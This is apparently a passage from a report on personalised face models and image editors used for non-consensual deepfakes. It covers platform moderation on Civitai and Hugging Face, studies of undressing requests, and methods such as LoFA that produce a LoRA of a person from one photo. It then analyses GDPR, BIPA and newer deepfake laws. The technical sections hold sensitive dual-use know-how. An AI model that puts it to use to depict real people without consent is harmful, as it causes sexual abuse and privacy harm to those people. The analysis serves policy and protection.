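The copies also give some evidence of what the models were for, which the Civitai listings did not. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, examined some of the files on Hugging Face. According to their names or descriptions, most were for use with base models made to produce pornography.

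Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the files it had examined, and the company removed some but not all of them. The accounts that had uploaded the files stayed open.

Hugging Face could have looked for the copies itself. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Renaming a file does not change its hash, so a site with a list of the deleted models' hashes could find exact copies automatically. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so to find altered copies the site would need weight-based detection like the methods Africa et al. and Qiu et al. developed.

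The ban made models of real people harder to find. None of these reports measures whether people made fewer fake images as a result.

### Copying a face from a single photo

By 2026, someone who wants a fake picture of a person often doesn't need a personalised model. Image editors such as Google's Nano Banana work from one photo and a written instruction, without training a model on the person, so protective perturbations like those of *Anti-DreamBooth* may do little against them.

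The large commercial services, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, refuse requests to undress someone (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026), but many open editors do not. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face. Given an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain instruction, seven of the top nine models returned an undressed version.

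AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing apps on the site, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what people asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. Of these, 83% aimed to undress or sexualise a person, and 95% of those targeted were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, the target was a minor. These figures describe only visitors to a few free apps, but they are direct evidence of what people wanted to make, which Hawkins and colleagues could not get from metadata.

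Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the findings on 30 July 2026, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked what checks the company applied and how people could report apps used to make sexual images of them. According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a gap in some developers' safeguards and said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. A few days later, AI Forensics responded with a prototype that automatically tests apps and flags those that can produce such images.

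General image editors are harder to moderate than models of real people were on Civitai. A host can delete a model named after an actress, but a general editor isn't made to depict a particular person, so its host has to restrict which edits it allows on anyone's photo.

### How well the editors keep a face

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) compares several editors by how far a face-similarity score drops after an edit. Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Kontext preserved the face best. On CelebSET, a collection of celebrity photos, Nano Banana's score dropped by 16.6% for hair edits and 23.0% for pose edits. Pose was generally the hardest change for the editors, probably because a single photo shows the face from one side and the editor has to generate the rest without a reference.

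Newer editors are better at keeping a person's face when they change a picture, at least in some cases. In one example from *MDMR-Bench* (2026), the task was to give a woman in one picture the pose of a girl in another. Nano Banana 2 changed the pose and kept the woman's face, while DreamOmni2 replaced her with the girl.

An image editor can also keep a face by copying too much of the photo. *Consistent text-to-image generation via scene de-contextualization* (2025) used the original Nano Banana to generate 12 pictures of one invented character in different scenes. The character stayed consistent apart from a hairstyle and one set of clothes, but six pictures showed mirrored poses and clothing.

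Ordinary likeness scores reward this. If $g$ and $r$ are the face-recognition network's lists of numbers for the generated face and the reference photo, the score is

$$\text{Sim}_{Ref} = \frac{g \cdot r}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

An exact copy of the reference face scores 1, even if the prompt asked for a different expression or viewpoint. *AnyPhoto* (2026) therefore compares the generated face mainly with a second photo, $t$, that shows the real person as the prompt describes them, instead of with the reference photo, $r$. Suppose two real photos of a woman score 0.7 against each other. A pasted copy of the first scores 1 against that photo but only 0.7 against the second. A faithful new portrait might score 0.7 against the first and 0.85 against the second, so it ranks above the copy when the second photo is used.

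### Predicting a LoRA in seconds

Some newer methods combine the speed of an editor with the stored model of DreamBooth. In *LoFA* (2025), a network looks at one photo of a face and directly outputs the weights of a LoRA for that person. It first predicts which parts of the base model a LoRA would change noticeably, then uses that map to predict the matrices $A$ and $B$. Its training examples for faces were about 3,100 ordinary DreamBooth LoRAs, and it learned by reducing

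$$\lambda_1\left(\lVert A-\hat A\rVert_1 + \lVert B-\hat B\rVert_1\right) + \lambda_2\,L_{diff}$$

where $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the predicted matrices and $L_{diff}$ is the usual diffusion loss with the predicted LoRA in place. The experiments used SDXL as the base model.

| Method | Face likeness | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.488 | 1 hour |
| DiffLoRA | 0.461 | 20 seconds |
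| HyperDreamBooth | 0.527 | 274 seconds |
| LoFA | 0.548 | 3.7 seconds |

DiffLoRA and HyperDreamBooth also predict LoRAs, though HyperDreamBooth then trains its prediction a little further. The LoFA team reimplemented both because no official code was available.

The comparison is probably unfair to DreamBooth. Its LoRAs learned from images that another generator, PhotoMaker, had made from a single photo, and *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) reports that PhotoMaker preserves identity poorly. Real photos from several angles would have given DreamBooth more to learn from. The hour of training is also not typical, since Dravid and colleagues trained their much smaller LoRAs in under four minutes.

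LoFA shows that someone can now make a shareable file, much like the ones Civitai deleted, from one photo in a few seconds.

### What fine-tuning still does better

Fine-tuning can learn a person's profile, smile and build from twenty snapshots, while an editor working from one portrait has to invent them. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) describes fine-tuning methods as often better at preserving identity, though slower and more demanding of computing power. Editors' weakness on pose changes fits the claim about identity. None of these studies compares a current editor with a LoRA on a current base model using the same set of real photos, so the size of the advantage in 2026 is unclear. It may be small for a single new portrait.

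A personalised model can be reused without the photos, and users can combine it with LoRAs for a style or with a base model that has no safety filters. "Celebrity" models on Civitai were downloaded more than 400 times each on average. Because the models can be reused, fine-tuning is most useful for people whom many users want to depict, or whom one user wants to depict many times, such as a character in a comic or the owner of an avatar.

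An image editor is a more immediate risk than a DreamBooth model to a private person whom someone wants to put in one fake picture, because it needs only one snapshot and leaves no model file for anyone to find.

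## How the law treats a model made to reproduce one person

A real person depicted by an uploaded LoRA can at least find the file and ask the site to remove it. Civitai deleted all its models of real people at once, so none of the people depicted had to prove a right to removal. Someone who wants one particular file deleted needs a legal claim. In the European Union, that claim depends mainly on whether the file, like the training photos, is personal data.

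In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to AI models. The Board, where national authorities agree common positions, answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board expects national authorities to take the utmost account of the opinion, though it is not a statute or a court ruling.

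### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so it doesn't apply to a model that its developer can show is anonymous. The EDPB accepts that a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone will extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model.

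Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. They take into account the cost, the time, the available technology and how distinctive the training records are. A model that anyone can download needs stronger resistance to attack than a model that only a company's employees can reach. The developer also has to document its case. Tests against known attacks, such as membership inference and reconstruction, prove resistance only to those attacks.

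The Board applies this test to models not designed to provide data about the people they were trained on. It concludes that models designed to do so cannot be anonymous, because they necessarily contain information about an identifiable person. Its first example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic that voice.

The same reasoning fits a DreamBooth model of a face, because it too is a generator fine-tuned on one person, in this case on images, so that its output resembles that person. The Board's example is a voice, but I know of no reason in its argument to treat a face differently. On this reading, the LoRA file is personal data, and anyone who stores, copies or uploads it is processing personal data.

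The Board counts inaccurate data that a model infers statistically as personal data, so the pictures can be covered even though the model guesses whatever the photos didn't show. Leaving out the name, as the people who re-uploaded Civitai's files as "Test model" did, doesn't help an uploader either. Information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, and studies by Yao and by Qiu and colleagues show that a hidden trigger word doesn't hide the face.

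A face model would probably fail the general test as well. A single prompt produces a picture of the person, and researchers have read features such as sex and eyeglasses from the weights alone. The Board also wants authorities to check documentation that includes the ratio of training data to parameters. Dravid and colleagues' LoRAs have about 10,000 parameters for every training picture.

The general test matters more for models of pets and objects. A model of a dog is not designed to provide data about a person, but its training photos may show the owner's child. Wu and colleagues recovered training photos from models of this kind, so the maker of a dog model can't assume that the model is anonymous.

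### Finding a lawful basis

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is its *controller* and needs one of six legal bases. For a face model, the most likely are consent and legitimate interests. Consent works well when the person depicted ordered the model, provided they knew what they were agreeing to and can withdraw their consent.

Legitimate interests is the basis that a fan who trains a model of an actress would have to use. The EDPB sets out three steps:

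1. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing has to be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would do.
3. The person's own interests and rights must not outweigh it.

Wanting to make fan art could pass the first step, but wanting to make sexual images of someone without their consent would fail it wherever the law forbids such images. The second step is harder to pass because an invented face would work for many pictures. At the third, authorities consider what the person could reasonably expect, including whether they posted the photo publicly and whether they know it is online. Someone who shares holiday photos with friends doesn't expect a friend to publish a tool that can draw that person in any scene. I doubt a public model of a private person could pass this step without consent.

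A model of a politician made for satire is easier to justify, because the GDPR leaves room for journalism and artistic expression, though national laws differ on how much. If the controller relies on legitimate interests, the person depicted has a right to object.

### Is a face model biometric data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The regulation defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification, so an ordinary photo doesn't automatically qualify.

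A face LoRA seems to meet the definition of biometric data. Training is technical processing of the person's features, and Yao found that face-recognition software can identify the person in the pictures the model generates. But Article 9's ban on processing such data also depends on the purpose. People train these models to generate pictures of someone, so the ban probably doesn't apply on this ground unless somebody uses the model for recognition, for example to produce reference pictures for a search system.

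Article 9 can also apply to what the photos show, because it covers data revealing health, religion or sex life. The EDPB left this subject out of its analysis but repeated a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on bulk data collection. If a company can't separate the items when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Five photos are easy to sort, so someone who includes one of a woman in a hospital bed has less excuse than a company that scraped a billion pages.

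The exception for data that people have made public themselves requires a clear, deliberate act by the person concerned, so a photo doesn't qualify just because it was online, for example in a friend's post.

### The exemption for private use

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. Someone who trains a model of their partner on their own computer to make a birthday card is almost certainly exempt. Someone who secretly trains a model of a colleague and never shows it to anybody may be exempt too, although a court could decide that this goes beyond private life.

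The exemption for personal activities doesn't cover publication to the general public. In the Lindqvist case (2003), the Court of Justice ruled that a Swedish parish volunteer who had described fellow volunteers on a web page could not claim it, because anyone on the internet could read the page. The same reasoning applies to a LoRA posted on a public site. A company that trains models for private customers can't use the exemption either, because the GDPR still covers businesses that supply the means for personal activities.

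The exemption therefore leaves the same gap as the technical defences. If a stranger trains a model of someone at home and keeps it there, data protection law may give that person no claim, even if they find out about it.

### Deleting one file and deleting its copies

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased if, for example, they withdraw their consent or the processing was unlawful. It is not clear how anyone could comply with a large general model. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the Hamburg data protection authority told Facebook and Instagram users that current technology can't remove the influence of data already used in training.

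In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, law professor Pesch (2025) writes that removing data from a language model is usually laborious but not impossible. Removal can also make the remaining people's data easier to extract, so a filter on the output may sometimes serve the person concerned better.

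This difficulty doesn't arise with a single LoRA file, because everything that training added concerns one subject. Deleting the file removes the likeness and leaves the base model working as before. The controller has to delete both the file and the training photos.

The EDPB confirms that authorities can order a developer to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. They may consider how serious the violation was and whether the developer could retrain the model without the unlawful data. An order to delete a model trained on data from millions of people would be drastic. But a face LoRA can't be retrained without its subject's photos, and the uploader loses only one file if it is deleted.

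Deletion gets much harder once other people have copies. A controller who must erase data must also tell those who received it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Board notes that this duty can apply between a model's developer and those who deploy it. A site that requires an account for downloads may be able to notify recipients, but it can't make thousands of them delete their copies, and those who keep the file for private use can claim the household exemption.

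Anyone who uploads a copy of such a model elsewhere becomes responsible for it. The European Data Protection Board expects a controller who takes over a model to check where its data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The Discord group that moved Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face knew why they had been deleted, and would struggle to show that it had made this check. But the person depicted has to find each copy, which may have been renamed, before they can act against whoever uploaded it.

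### The Hamburg view of language models

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that language models store no personal data. If the same were true of a face model, the person it reproduces could demand deletion of the training photos and the generated pictures, but not of the model.

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) bases its argument on tokens. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model never stores the whole name. It learns how the pieces relate, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). HmbBfDI regards this as a pattern of the language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller.

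It then compares tokens with what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these serves to point to a particular person or something belonging to them, whereas a fragment like "ller" does not.

Researchers have extracted personal details from language models, but HmbBfDI argues that the law counts only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and checking the result requires access to the original training data. HmbBfDI concludes that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, that nobody can demand that their data be erased from the model itself, and that unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

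Critics dispute this even for language models. Pesch says it is false to claim in general that extraction is unlikely or difficult, and points out that a user can get training data from a chatbot with a question as simple as "Who is…". *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which people altered specific facts in a model, although HmbBfDI had also said that no one could adjust specific learned values without risking the whole model.

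Whatever its merits for language models, the reasoning doesn't reach a model made for one face. HmbBfDI limited its paper to language models, and each step of the argument fails for DreamBooth:

- **Fragments.** A token like "ller" appears in countless names and words. A DreamBooth trigger word stands for one person. By HmbBfDI's own standard, this is the targeted association that makes a vehicle number personal data.
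- **Aggregation.** The paper relies on training to dissolve individuals into general patterns. A footnote cites the Danish authority's comparison of a model to a statistical report. Five photos of one woman contain no crowd for her to disappear into.
- **Effort.** Nobody needs an attack to get a likeness out of a face model, because producing it is what the model is for. The user types the trigger word, and anyone who knows the person can check the result.

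HmbBfDI also required a legal basis for fine-tuning on personal data, so even under its old view, anyone who trained a face model without a legal basis would have broken the law. The old view would have made a difference only to what happened to the file afterwards.

HmbBfDI has since given up the view. In its activity report for 2025, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, it writes that the EDPB's opinion replaces its own theses and that it now applies the opinion. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority had already dropped the view explicitly at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training.

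Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) now concentrates on safeguards in the system around a model, such as filters. That works for a chatbot whose operator can block questions about a named person. But someone who downloads a LoRA runs it on their own computer, where there may be no operator and no filter.

Another case in the same report shows that a person's share of the training data can matter. Hamburg's police wanted to train video-surveillance software on footage from two city squares. The software's developer told HmbBfDI that the model stored only abstract parameters and that Hamburg's footage was a very small part of the training data, which made reconstruction practically impossible. HmbBfDI raised no fundamental objection. By contrast, a face LoRA is fine-tuned mostly or entirely on the subject's photos.

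### Lensa's Magic Avatars

Most legal argument about face models concerns people who never agreed to have one made, but the photo app Lensa, by Prisma Labs, offered them to customers who wanted one. In November 2022 it launched "magic avatars", stylised portraits of the user. Users had to upload between eight and 20 pictures of themselves, according to Privacy World's *AI Avatar App Is the Latest Target of BIPA Class Action Litigation* (2023).

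Prisma said at the time that it retrained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion for each customer, which is the DreamBooth approach sold as a paid service. The company said it permanently erased the photos and the customer's copy of the model once the avatars were ready. If so, the customer kept only the pictures, and Prisma had already done what an erasure request would require.

Five Illinois residents, one of them a child, sued Prisma in February 2023. Their complaint, *Flora et al. v. Prisma Labs, Inc*, alleges that the company took the "facial geometry" from uploaded photos and used it to make the avatars and to train its own algorithms to "perform better", in the company's words. Deleting the customer's copy of the model would not remove what the company's general algorithms had learned.

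The plaintiffs relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which lets individuals sue companies directly. Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs* lists their claims, including that Prisma failed to set a written schedule for destroying biometric data or get written permission before collecting it. Prisma called the allegations baseless, according to The Fashion Law's *AI Avatar Generator Lensa Lands on Receiving End of Biometric Data Lawsuit* (2023).

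No court decided who was right, because Lensa's terms of use sent disputes to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. The plaintiffs argued that the clause was too unfair to enforce, but Judge Charles Breyer rejected that argument and ordered arbitration on 8 August 2023, as Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023) reports.

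The case against Prisma left open whether fine-tuning on selfies falls under BIPA. The statute covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs. Prisma's opponents could argue that a model that redraws a face from new angles must have captured its geometry. The company could answer that training only reduces errors in estimating noise and never measures a face. Using software to find and crop faces before training might count as scanning even if the training doesn't.

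A second suit, by Tyrone Brantley, concerned pictures from the web rather than selfies given to Lensa. He alleged that Prisma had used his biometric data from LAION-5B, the public collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion. Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024) reports that Judge Jorge Alonso dismissed the case on 6 August 2024 because Brantley lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, and the Illinois court had no jurisdiction over Prisma in his case.

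Brantley failed to show a clear link between the pictures he had posted on sites such as Facebook and Tinder and Prisma's alleged violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prisma Labs Skirts BIPA Suit Over Training of Its AI Photo App* (2024). The subject of a LoRA would find this link easier to show, because the file generates their face on request. They might still have trouble finding out who made the file and which court could hear the case.

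### Laws aimed at tools and images

Data protection and biometric laws cover the use of a person's data, while several newer laws cover what a tool can make or what a picture shows.

| Law | Does it reach the model? | Does it reach the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes, if someone distributes it or makes it available | Yes, if someone knowingly makes an unauthorised likeness public |
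| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes, for intimate images that someone publishes or threatens to publish |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Yes, including possession | No, but older UK laws do |
| EU directive on violence against women | No | Yes, for sexual deepfakes that someone makes public |
| EU ban on "nudify" systems | Complete systems, but perhaps not a LoRA file alone | Not directly |

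Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice and likeness. It became known as a law for musicians, but it also allows civil suits against people who distribute a tool whose main purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness without authorisation. A LoRA of one actress fits this description closely because it has hardly any other use. Stable Diffusion can draw the same actress, but it doesn't fit because it is a general image generator.

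Tennessee's ELVIS Act is unusual among laws on adults' likenesses because the subject can sue before anyone makes a harmful picture. It doesn't cover someone who trains a model and keeps it. A sharing site based outside Tennessee could dispute the state's jurisdiction or invoke the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, with some exceptions. The ban covers AI-made images that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

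Training, possessing or sharing a model is not an offence under this Act. A woman who finds a LoRA of herself can demand that the site remove an explicit sample picture from the model's page, but the site can keep hosting the LoRA that made it. Drawings and obviously stylised images also fall outside the Act's definition of a forgery.

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes an offence covering image generators for child sexual abuse. The bill makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating such images, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. "Anything" includes electronic information, so a LoRA file counts even without a program to run it.

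This is the only law in the table that clearly reaches a model someone keeps at home, because it covers possession. Liability depends on what the maker built or adapted the model for, so an ordinary portrait model of one's own child is not an offence. Prosecutors may therefore need evidence of that purpose from the training pictures, the captions or the weights, and the detection method by Africa and colleagues could help.

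The bill was in its final stages in Parliament in spring 2026, so the date the offence takes effect needs to be checked. The offence doesn't protect adults. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban tools that digitally undress people in photos.

**European Union.** A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter sexually explicit images of someone without consent and then make them public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to write this into national law. The offence doesn't cover the model itself or images that stay private, because it applies only when images are made public.

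In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems for making child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the provisional agreement, companies would have until 2 December 2026 to comply, but the final published text will determine the deadline.

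A LoRA file may not count as an AI system under the AI Act, although a website that undresses people in uploaded photos plainly does. The EDPB notes that the Act treats a model as only a component, which becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A site that lets users generate pictures with the file therefore provides a system, while a site that only offers the file for download can argue that it doesn't.

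The AI Act also exempts individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes. Someone who downloads a LoRA of a classmate and makes sexual pictures at home may therefore fall outside the ban, and the directive's offence applies only if they make the pictures public.
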